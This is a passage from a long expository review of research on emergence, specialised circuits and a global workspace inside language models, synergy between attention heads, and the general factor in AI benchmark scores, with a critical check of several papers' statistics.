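Krakauer and colleagues think that a jump in accuracy has little to do with emergence. A computer program may be useless until its programmer adds the final loop, and then work perfectly. Its accuracy jumps, but they would not call the new ability emergent.

For them, emergence requires a new and simpler level of description. Engineers can predict how water will flow from bulk properties such as pressure, without following each molecule, and this works whether or not the water changes abruptly. Krakauer and colleagues would therefore call an ability of a language model emergent only if the model succeeds at the task by using new internal summaries that leave out most of the detail. They list five possible signs:

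- a new internal organisation that appears as the system grows
- a rapid change of organisation, like a phase transition
- compressed internal representations that the system uses
- a new set of basic elements for encoding patterns
- abilities from one task that help to solve different ones

They expect at least some of these to be present, and the last is close to transfer. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a network that learned only from sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found inside it a representation of the board that nobody had supplied. The example involves no jump and no increase in size. Krakauer and colleagues still consider the case unproven, because the representation may be a large collection of rules of thumb and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

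Lubana and colleagues take a position between this one and Wei's. They require a jump, but also require that several tasks improve together and that the model learn a structure that explains the improvement. In their experiment, grammar is such a structure because every task that involves writing sentences depends on it.

The letter-answering program would probably fail Krakauer's test because an engineer designed its connections. It is still integrated, and it would become able to answer the letter as soon as the engineer made the last connection. A system can therefore be integrated without being emergent in Krakauer's strict sense.

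### Reading a jump in a score

A jump can also occur in a system with no integration. Suppose the side-by-side program takes an exam of ten unrelated questions on chess, translation and travel, and passes only if it answers all of them correctly. As its components improve from 80% to 99% accuracy, its chance of passing rises from 11% to 90%. The components never exchange results, and only the marking scheme combines their work. Conversely, integration could improve without a jump if engineers connected the components with a faulty link and repaired it gradually.

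A more informative test is to compare a system's score on a combined task with the product of its scores on the parts. A score far below the product, as in *OMEGA*, suggests that the system has trouble combining its skills, though a longer problem might also make each step harder. A score above the product is harder to interpret, because later steps might correct earlier mistakes, which would be a form of integration, or some problems might be easy at every step.

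*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists under a different metric, a different prompt and separate scoring of easy and hard problems, and then looking for the mechanism behind it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time, and interprets this as a real reorganisation of the model. Simultaneous changes in continuous measures are less likely to be a scoring artefact, but one new skill, such as forming whole words, could affect all of them without any exchange between subsystems.

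Sudden gains only partly support the hindsight claim. If a model can already combine its skills, testers can forecast a jump from its accuracy on the parts. For example, an improvement from 90% to 95% per step should raise success on a ten-step task from 35% to 60%. If the model still has to learn to combine its skills, testers can't foresee the jump by testing the parts separately. They should also test short combinations, because a model that begins to solve two-step problems may soon solve much longer ones.

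## Specialised circuits and a shared workspace inside language models

In 2026, three research groups looked inside language models for separate parts that carry out different skills and exchange results. Engineers hadn't designed such parts into the models, so any that the researchers found must have developed during training.

### Neurons with specialities

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Pengrui Han and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, have specialised parts like those of the human brain. They used 46 tasks in four domains that largely depend on different brain networks. The language tasks included choosing between "is" and "are". Formal reasoning covered arithmetic, logic and code, which in people engage the multiple-demand network. Physical reasoning included deciding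 whether an object would float, and social reasoning included working out how someone would feel after losing a competition.

Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron that helps with addition should respond differently to the two problems, and the difference should affect whether the model answers 101 or 102. Researchers could check this by running the model on the first problem, giving one neuron the activation (output) it had on the second, and seeing whether the answer changed. But the models had 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons of the type Han and colleagues studied, so testing them one by one would take far too long.

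Attribution patching estimates the effect of every such swap at once. For each neuron, it calculates:

attribution = (activation on 86 + 15 − activation on 86 + 16) × gradient

The gradient is how much the model's score for 101, relative to its score for 102, would rise if the neuron's activation rose slightly. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on the first problem and 1 on the second, with a gradient of 0.2, its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. The attribution is zero if the gradient is zero, because the change in activation has no effect on the answer, or if the neuron's activation is the same on both problems.

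For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's attributions over all the problems and kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest totals. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With 2,000 neurons on each list, that would mean about 460 shared neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains. When a program sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups closely matched the four domains. Sorting them by the wording of the problems matched the domains much less closely, so shared vocabulary can't fully explain the result.

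The separation was far from complete, however, since two random lists of 2,000 neurons would share only a handful, not 120. The contrast also depended on how many neurons the researchers counted. With the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, partly because longer lists overlap more by chance.

Attribution patching is an approximation, since it assumes that a large change in activation has the same effect per unit as a small one. The researchers therefore followed it with ablation, replacing the activations of neurons important for one task while the model worked on a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

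| Domain of the ablated neurons | Number of tasks | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

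These losses probably overstate how much the models depended on the neurons. The replacement activations came from the other problem in each pair, so they pushed the model towards a wrong answer. For example, a model working on 86 + 15 would receive some of its activations from 86 + 16. In one model, the researchers also tried replacing each neuron's activation with its average value, which removes information without misleading the model. The loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses in other domains were about 0.6 points, so the neurons were specialised, though other neurons could apparently do much of the same work.

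In one example, the researchers asked a model to compare a rubber band left in a hot car with one kept at room temperature. When they silenced its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When they silenced its physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. A group of neurons is close to being a module if silencing it has so little effect on other abilities.

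### What GPT-2 lacked

Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters. It got both problems right in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3–9% of the reasoning pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it tended to give the same answer to both problems. The neurons important for language were distinct from those important for reasoning, but the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were not clearly separated from each other. The researchers concluded that specialisation depends on a model being able to solve the tasks.

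This comparison shows that the method doesn't find specialised neurons in every model, but it provides little evidence about when they appear. If a model can't do arithmetic, attribution patching has no successful calculation to trace. GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training. Researchers would need to study models of intermediate ability, or copies of one model saved during training, to learn whether specialised neurons develop before an ability or together with it.

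Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation prevents interference. Predicting a word near the end of a detective novel might require deduction about the suspects, an understanding of their motives and knowledge of how a bullet travels. If the same neurons handled all three, the calculations could get mixed up, and learning more about physics could overwrite what the model had learned about people. In brains, specialisation might also save energy by keeping most neurons quiet, but training doesn't reward language models for keeping neurons inactive. The experiments don't test the interference explanation directly.

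Solving the mystery would also require the different kinds of reasoning to build on one another, and none of the 46 tasks was designed to test that. The researchers propose that language neurons, some of which lie in the early layers, interpret the text and pass the result to neurons that reason about it. Yet ablating language neurons lowered scores in the other domains by less than half a point, although many of the reasoning problems were written in ordinary English. This may be because the language tasks mostly tested grammar, and a model can often understand a question without tracking whether a noun is singular. The researchers also measured each neuron only at the last position before the answer, after the model had read the question. The results are strong evidence for the composition claim, that intelligence is made of parts, but they provide almost no evidence about the connection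 claim.

### Information that only a pair can carry

Synergy is information that two sources provide together but neither provides alone. The simplest case uses two random bits and their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

| First bit | Second bit | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who knows only one of two bits has no idea whether their exclusive-or is 0 or 1. They need both bits to know the answer for certain.

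Information theorists express this by dividing the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, give about a target, Y, into four parts that can't be negative:

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic
I(Y; X₁) = redundant + unique to X₁
I(Y; X₂) = redundant + unique to X₂

For the exclusive-or, each source alone gives 0 bits of information about Y, so the redundant and unique parts must all be 0. The two sources together give 1 bit, which must be synergistic. If both sources were instead copies of Y, each would give 1 bit and the pair would also give 1 bit, all of it redundant. In more complicated cases, the three equations can't determine the four unknowns, so researchers must add a definition of redundancy, and the amount of synergy they find depends partly on which definition they choose.

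In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) looked for synergy between attention heads, the components of a language model that bring information from earlier words to the current one. They gave models 60 prompts, ranging from correcting grammar to inventing a sport for Mars, and recorded how strongly each head responded as the model wrote its answer. For every pair of heads, they estimated how much information the two carried jointly from one step to the next, and how much they duplicated. They then ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

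Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. The researchers found this pattern in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They also found it in a DeepSeek model that sends each input to a few specialised "experts", where they compared experts instead of heads. They call the middle region a synergistic core. An earlier study had found a similar arrangement in the human brain, with more redundancy in sensory and motor regions and more synergy in the regions between them.

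Saved copies of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, show that the core was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. The network's design stayed the same throughout, so the design alone can't explain the core.

### Damaging and training the core

To test whether the core affects performance, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues added random noise to a quarter of the heads and ran the models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Noise in the most synergistic heads lowered scores much more than noise in randomly chosen heads. Noise in the most redundant heads lowered scores the least, as expected if other heads carried the same information.

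Other researchers have removed some middle layers from a model with little loss of performance, which seems to conflict with this result. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that those researchers used tests that did not require much integration. That could be right, but to show it, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues would need to remove the same layers and compare performance on tasks that require different amounts of integration.

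They also tried training only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics. With reinforcement learning, training the most synergistic half led to higher MATH scores than training a random half or the most redundant half. The gap was about 1.4 times the typical spread between runs for the random half and about 5 times for the most redundant half. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns by imitating worked solutions, it made no significant difference which half they trained.

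The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning encouraging a model to generalise, while imitation encourages it to memorise. If so, the core would matter most for applying knowledge to new problems. But the two versions were also trained on different data, which may account for some of the difference. The researchers did only five runs of each kind, and for reinforcement learning they reported the best of six saved copies from each run, chosen by their scores on the MATH test itself. This raises all the scores somewhat, especially when scores fluctuate during training. The result needs repeating on a larger model, with the copies chosen on one set of problems and scored on another.

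Synergy between two heads also may not mean that they exchange results. In the exclusive-or example, the two bits are independent and never affect each other. Whatever calculates the exclusive-or combines them. Two heads could likewise carry joint information because a third component combines their outputs, or because both respond to something in an earlier layer. The measurements recorded only the strength of each head's output, as a single number, so they could not show what information the heads carried. They also left out the type of neuron that Han and colleagues studied.

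### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, is an account of how specialised parts of the brain share information. In this theory, many processors work at the same time and without our awareness, on tasks such as recognising a face or keeping the body upright. A little information at a time enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other processors. Someone who notices rain can then say so, remember the washing on the line and decide to run outside, although speech, memory and movement depend on different parts of the brain.

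According to the theory, information that enters the workspace becomes conscious in the sense that a person can report it and reason with it. Philosophers disagree about whether this would also explain subjective experience. Either way, a workspace could contribute to general intelligence by letting specialised parts combine in ways that nobody had planned. It would be the kind of part that Yudkowsky's supersystem relies on, one that serves nearly every talent.

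Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in the Claude models made by their employer, Anthropic. They began with information that a model could put into words, because psychologists usually identify conscious information by asking people to report it. They took no position on whether the models have experiences.

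### The Jacobian lens

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The final version of this list determines the next token. Earlier versions may contain information that the model uses but that does not appear in its output.

The Jacobian lens translates these earlier versions into words. It first measures how a small change in the residual stream would affect what the model writes:

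Jₗ = E[∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(l, t)]

- h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer *l* and token position *t*.
- h(final, t′) is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one.
- ∂ ÷ ∂ is how much each number in the final list changes when each number in the earlier list changes slightly. A table of all these values is called a Jacobian.
- E is the average over many positions in 1,000 passages of text.

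The lens then applies this average to one particular residual stream:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jₗh))

Here W is the model's own table for converting the final list into a score for every token. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. These probabilities rank every token in the model's vocabulary, and the top tokens describe what the residual stream contains.

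Averaging across passages separates a concept from how the model uses it in any one passage. Suppose a pattern of activity raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one passage, 1 in another and 2 in a third. In the first passage, which is about counting legs, it also raises the score of "eight" by 3, but it has no effect on "eight" in the other two. The averages are 2 for "spider" and 1 for "eight", so the lens associates the pattern mainly with spiders.

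Each token has a lens vector, the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token. At any one position, only about 25 lens vectors are noticeably active. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as everything that a few lens vectors can represent when added together. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the residual stream, so most of what the model represented lay outside it.

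### Five properties of a workspace

People can report conscious information, call it to mind deliberately, reason with it and apply it to many tasks, while much other mental work goes on without it. Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-space for these five properties, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They first asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", the lens showed the word "soccer". When they swapped the lens vector for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". To compare the J-space with the rest of the model's activity, they recorded the full pattern of activity for each concept and divided it into a part inside the J-space, with 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped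 the remainder.

The researchers could also change what was in the J-space by instructing the model. When they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly, but the lens showed "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Instructions to ignore a concept only partly worked, much as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

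To test reasoning, they asked the model to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. After they swapped the vectors for spider and ant, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this worked on 70% of 50 similar questions in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

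The researchers made swaps at different depths to check whether the spider vector simply contains the number 8, which would mean the swap had replaced the answer directly. Swaps of the animal had to happen earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to have identified the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs.

Many different processes can use the same vector. After the researchers swapped France's vector for China's, the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked about France. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 53%. The swap worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or because the lens doesn't capture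 how it represents them.

The fifth property is selectivity, which the researchers tested with passages in Spanish and other languages. After they swapped Spanish for French in the J-space, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. When they asked it for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore have had information about the language outside the J-space, and that information was enough for a routine task like continuing the text but not for answering questions about the language.

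### Suppressing the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues next suppressed most of the J-space's contents at once. At each token, they removed the ten most active lens vectors from a range of layers. They left in place the vectors for tokens the model was about to write, to avoid simply blocking its answer.

With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions such as the one about the spider fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The researchers then tested the model on 14 tasks. It did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding answers in a given text, and judging whether a review was positive or a sentence was grammatical. But it did much worse than the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at translation, analogies, summaries, decoding a simple cipher, answering trivia and writing sonnets.

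The model also lost much less of its ability to solve arithmetic word problems when it could write out its working. It can read back the intermediate results it writes down, so the text partly substitutes for the J-space.

Many separate skills survived while more complex abilities failed, which resembles what the connection claim predicts. But the division isn't entirely neat. Trivia questions often require just one fact, yet performance on them fell, while multiple-choice questions about facts were barely affected. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. Suppressing the J-space also removes both information and the means of sharing it, so a model that has lost "spider" can't count a spider's legs, however well its parts are connected.

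Another experiment came closer to cutting connections by disabling the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that best relayed J-space information from one token to another. The researchers inserted a concept, such as lightning, into the model's activity while it read a message, and asked it whether it had detected an inserted thought. The model normally named the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% with these heads disabled. Disabling the same number of other heads caused no such fall. On ordinary text, disabling the relaying heads changed the model's top prediction for the next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the other heads.

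In this study, the researchers blocked a route between positions, and the model lost an ability that depended on that route while its ordinary predictions hardly changed. This is the best evidence from the three studies that a specific ability depends on communication within a model. But the ability is an unusual kind of self-report, and the researchers did not repeat the test with a broad set of unfamiliar problems. The result therefore supports the connection claim for this one ability but does not show that general intelligence depends on such communication.

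### How closely the J-space resembles the brain's workspace

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the leading theory of how the brain might implement a global workspace. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research". They wrote it after several exchanges with one of the Anthropic researchers, who added some analyses partly in response to their questions.

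One of these questions was about ignition, the sudden change in the human brain when information becomes conscious. A faint image either triggers widespread activity or quickly fades, with little in between. Gurnee and colleagues tested for a similar effect by giving the model mixtures of two country names. In the early layers, the model's activity changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the J-space begins to hold meaningful content, the activity switched sharply from one country to the other. Dehaene and Naccache had first written that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated", and they treat this later result as a step towards that.

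They also thought that 25 active concepts seemed too many, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory. However, several lens vectors may describe the same idea. In a further experiment, the model processed long lists of unrelated words, and only about six were present in the J-space at any time, with one or two in any single layer. With a list of animals, almost all the animals were present at once, including some that the model had not yet processed. The J-space seemed to be representing the category "animals" rather than storing each word.

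Other differences are harder to dismiss. Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain's workspace to consist largely of dedicated cells with long connections, while the J-space uses the same neurons as the model's other processing. Brain activity also circulates in loops, which can sustain a thought for some time. A language model processes each token in one pass from the first layer to the last, although later layers can build on earlier ones and the model can read back what it has written. Dehaene and Naccache also urge caution in comparing Claude with people because it lacks a body and a lasting memory of events, and has a different sense of self.

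Gurnee and colleagues describe several limits of their method. The lens has a vector for each token, so it can miss concepts that take more than one token to name. It might list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. Some of its readings make no sense to the researchers, and the lens could be failing to detect a workspace in the early layers. They don't know what causes information to enter the J-space.

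### Finding parts and connections in the same model

The three studies are compatible partly because they divide a model in different ways. Han and colleagues compared neurons, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues mostly compared attention heads, and Gurnee and colleagues studied patterns that can spread across many components. A neuron could specialise in arithmetic and also contribute to the pattern for "nine". This illustrates Wimsatt's point that understanding a complex system may require several ways of dividing it into parts.

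Together, these studies suggest that specialisation and integration can develop in one network trained on one objective. Pythia-1B developed its synergistic core by learning to predict text. Gurnee and colleagues found a J-space in a Claude model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Han's six models had been trained as assistants, but earlier research suggests that this training leaves most of their specialised circuits unchanged. These findings fit both Yudkowsky's picture of interdependent parts and the single-principle view, since predicting text seems to have produced the parts and some of the connections between them.

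However, the evidence for specialised parts and for a workspace comes from different models. Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the activity outside the J-space consists of clearly separate modules, and Han and colleagues did not look for a workspace between their groups of neurons. A more direct test would be to find the neurons for physical and social reasoning in one model, then disable the attention heads that relay J-space information. If the model could still predict where a ball would roll and what someone believed, but could no longer work out where that person would look for the ball, it would need those connections to combine the two kinds of reasoning.

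None of the researchers measured when a model becomes general. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues came closest by following Pythia-1B through training, but they observed gradual growth and did not compare it with the range of tasks the model could do. Gurnee and colleagues don't know when the J-space appears in training or whether it appears suddenly. Knowing exactly when it appears would not show when a model becomes general, because a model that only planned train journeys might also benefit from a shared workspace. Researchers would need to save copies of a model throughout training, look for specialised neurons and a workspace in each, and test each on kinds of task it was not prepared for.

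## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so their scores form a positive manifold, and researchers can extract a general factor from them. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tracked this factor over time. He treated 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests.

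### Components and effective dimensionality

Krakauer used principal component analysis, the method that produced the general factor for Ana, Ben, Carla, Dan and Eve. For example, their vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.8. After rescaling, each test has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 2. The first component is the combination that captures the most variance. Here it is the sum of the two scores divided by √2, and its variance is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8) ÷ 2 = 1.8, or 90% of the total. The second component is the difference between the scores divided by √2, and it has the remaining variance of 0.2. Statisticians call these variances eigenvalues.

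Effective dimensionality uses all the eigenvalues to estimate how many separate dimensions the scores have:

effective dimensionality = (sum of eigenvalues)² ÷ (sum of squared eigenvalues)

For vocabulary and arithmetic, this is 2² ÷ (1.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.22. It would be 1 if the two tests were perfectly correlated and 2 if they were uncorrelated, so they behave almost like one test. For all four invented tests, it is about 2.

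### A strong factor that seems to weaken

Krakauer's five core benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Nineteen models had scores on all five. The first component explained 90% of the variance in their scores, compared with 40–60% in human tests, and the effective dimensionality was 1.23.

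He then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis without GPQA Diamond. The last column of the table corrects an error in the second eigenvalues.

| Period | Models | Variance on first component | Second eigenvalue, as reported | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
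| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first followed the same approach, using larger models and more data, which improved every ability together. They then began to specialise, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in the last period. He thinks specialised abilities are growing beneath the general factor, and compares the result to Minsky's society of mind.

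### Too few models in the first and last periods

A common rule counts a component as a separate factor if its eigenvalue is above 1, meaning that it captures more variance than a single test. By this rule, the reported figures show two factors in the first and last periods. But four tests, each rescaled to a variance of 1, have a total variance of 4. If the first component captures 79% of that, only 0.84 remains for the others, so a second eigenvalue of 1.24 is impossible.

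The error comes from mixing two definitions of variance. The rescaling step divides by the number of models, *N*, while the next step divides by *N* − 1. This inflates every eigenvalue by a factor of *N* ÷ (*N* − 1), which matters little for 1,000 models but adds 50% for three. Multiplying by (*N* − 1) ÷ *N* brings the first period's second eigenvalue down to 0.83, below the threshold. The corrected values for the two middle periods match those in the paper's appendix. The last period's corrected value, 1.41, is still above 1.

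However, chance alone can produce an eigenvalue above 1 in a small sample. To measure this, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which removes any real correlation between benchmarks, and recalculated the eigenvalues. He kept a component only if its eigenvalue was larger than 95% of the corresponding shuffled ones. The first component passed in all seven analyses, but the second never did. The second came closest with six benchmarks and nine models, where its eigenvalue was 1.49 and the threshold was 1.92.

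Krakauer couldn't run this check on the last period because it had only four models for four benchmarks. In another period, with seven models and the same four benchmarks, the threshold for the first eigenvalue was 2.56. The last period's first eigenvalue is also about 2.56 (64% of 4), but smaller samples produce larger eigenvalues by chance, so the threshold for four models would probably have been higher. The last period therefore has too few scores to confirm a general factor, let alone show that it has split in two. Krakauer describes the second factor as suggestive and says that it needs more data.

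### Did the factor weaken?

The two middle periods, with seven models in each, allow a better comparison. On all five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%. It passed the shuffling test both times, which shows that each period had a general factor but not that the factor weakened. On the four benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.73. By the usual approximation, a single correlation of 0.73 among seven models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.96.

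The difference could also come from the range of models. Later models tend to beat earlier ones at everything, which strengthens correlations in any group of models released over a long period. Krakauer argues that this hardly matters within about six months. But the earlier of these two periods lasted 13 months, and he estimates that scores on MATH rose by about 34 percentage points a year. Part of the 92% may therefore reflect general progress during those 13 months.

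Saturation could have a similar effect. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and a benchmark becomes less informative as models approach its maximum. If every model scores between 96% and 98%, their ranking may depend on a few badly written questions. The scores will then correlate only weakly with scores on other benchmarks, even if the models are no more specialised than before.

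Krakauer tested the effect of release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model fell above or below it. The first component's share dropped from 90% to 77% for the 19 models, but all ten correlations remained positive. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the general factor. This method doesn't remove differences in size and training budget, which can be large even among models released in the same month.

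Missing scores make the comparisons harder. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that 42% of its score table is filled, although its count of 246 filled cells out of 546 comes to 45%. The gaps aren't random, because nobody could test early models on benchmarks that didn't exist yet, and companies often stop reporting scores on old benchmarks. Only four benchmarks could be compared across all four periods, and most of the 39 models lacked at least one of the five core scores.

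According to one passage, effective dimensionality on the five benchmarks rose to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived. This can't be true of the full set of 19 models. If the first component captures 90% of the variance, effective dimensionality is at most 1 ÷ 0.9², or about 1.23, the figure the paper gives elsewhere.

### Trade-offs created by the method

To look for specialisation, Krakauer removed the first component and calculated the correlations among what remained. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond had the strongest negative correlation, at −0.80. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, models trade off some abilities against others.

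But removing the first component makes most of these negative correlations inevitable. Suppose a model scores 80 on each of five benchmarks, and its successor scores 90 on programming and 80 on the other four. The successor's average is 82, so it is 8 points above its average on programming and 2 points below it on the others. It appears to have become worse at those four, although its scores on them haven't changed.

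In Krakauer's data, all five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score from its five scores. Each model's five remainders then add up to roughly zero. If they vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25, whatever the models are like. The observed −0.24 is therefore not evidence of a trade-off. After Krakauer removed only the effect of release date, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond still correlated at +0.47, so models that were good at one tended to be good at the other.

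The pattern of the remaining correlations is more informative than their average. MATH stayed positively correlated with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K with HumanEval, which could reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine procedures. The strong negative correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond also appeared in both middle periods. This is a plausible sign of specialisation, but the evidence comes from seven models per period and a second component that shuffled data could easily produce.

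Krakauer also found that the weights in the first component shifted once the analysis included DeepSeek V3. Treated as a vector in five-dimensional space, the weights rotated by 6.4°. He suggests that models were using tools such as code interpreters for procedural work. But removing DeepSeek V3 alone rotated the vector by 5.6°, so most of the change may come from one unusual model. He also notes that the benchmarks were designed to test models without tools, which makes tools an unlikely explanation for the scores.

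### Larger samples

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed public test results for 591 models. The correlations among the 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45–0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

That figure isn't directly comparable with Krakauer's 90%, because Ilić and Gignac used factor analysis, which separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. A first component includes some of both. For 12 tests with an average correlation of 0.73, the first component must capture at least (1 + 11 × 0.73) ÷ 12, or 75%, of the variance. This is close to the 77% Krakauer found after removing the effect of release date.

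Ilić and Gignac expected four broad abilities beneath the general factor, as in human intelligence, but their model of this structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a general factor and one other factor, for knowledge and reading, fitted better. Most of the tests came from the same multiple-choice collection, and none tested spatial ability, memory span or speed. This narrow selection may have made the general factor look stronger than it is.

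The 591 models may also be less independent than 591 people would be, because many public models are modified copies of a few originals. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names and parameter counts, but models with different names can still derive from the same original. Their results were similar in two larger samples with less strict filtering, although those samples contained more related models.

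They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement. A test measures intelligence in their sense only if the problems are new to the person or model taking it. Their example is Watson, the IBM computer that beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that the win was weak evidence of intelligence, because IBM had designed Watson for *Jeopardy!* questions, and proposed giving computers a set of intelligence tests designed for them. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* similarly argues that a benchmark score combines a system's ability with its exposure to similar material, and that outsiders cannot separate the two when the training data is secret.

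Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures, ranging from an unrelated ability for each benchmark to one ability behind all of them. They preferred a structure in which each answer depends on a general ability and an ability specific to the question's benchmark. This structure fitted the correlations between questions much better than six unrelated abilities did, and it predicted held-back answers better than a single general ability did.

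This structure predicted the held-back answers only about as well as one with six unrelated abilities. Some flexible structures still fitted well after the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a benchmark's name is an incomplete guide to what its questions measure. Hardy and colleagues warn that this type of structure tends to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has checked whether it also does so for language models.

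Their general factor rose reliably with the number of parameters, while most of the benchmark-specific abilities hardly changed. One exception was the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which also rose with size. Ilić and Gignac had found a weaker relationship. In their data, the number of parameters explained about a quarter of the variation in the general factor, and most of the gain came below 10 billion parameters. A general factor that rises with size fits a single-cause explanation, but a larger model could also improve at many unrelated skills because it has more capacity.

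Hardy and colleagues also found better evidence of specialisation than Krakauer's negative correlations provide. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the ability specific to an instruction-following benchmark, and worse on the one specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. This links a difference in abilities to a particular kind of training. The researchers caution against treating the link as causal, because they did not control the models' training and the estimate for MuSR varied considerably.

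### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assigns each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

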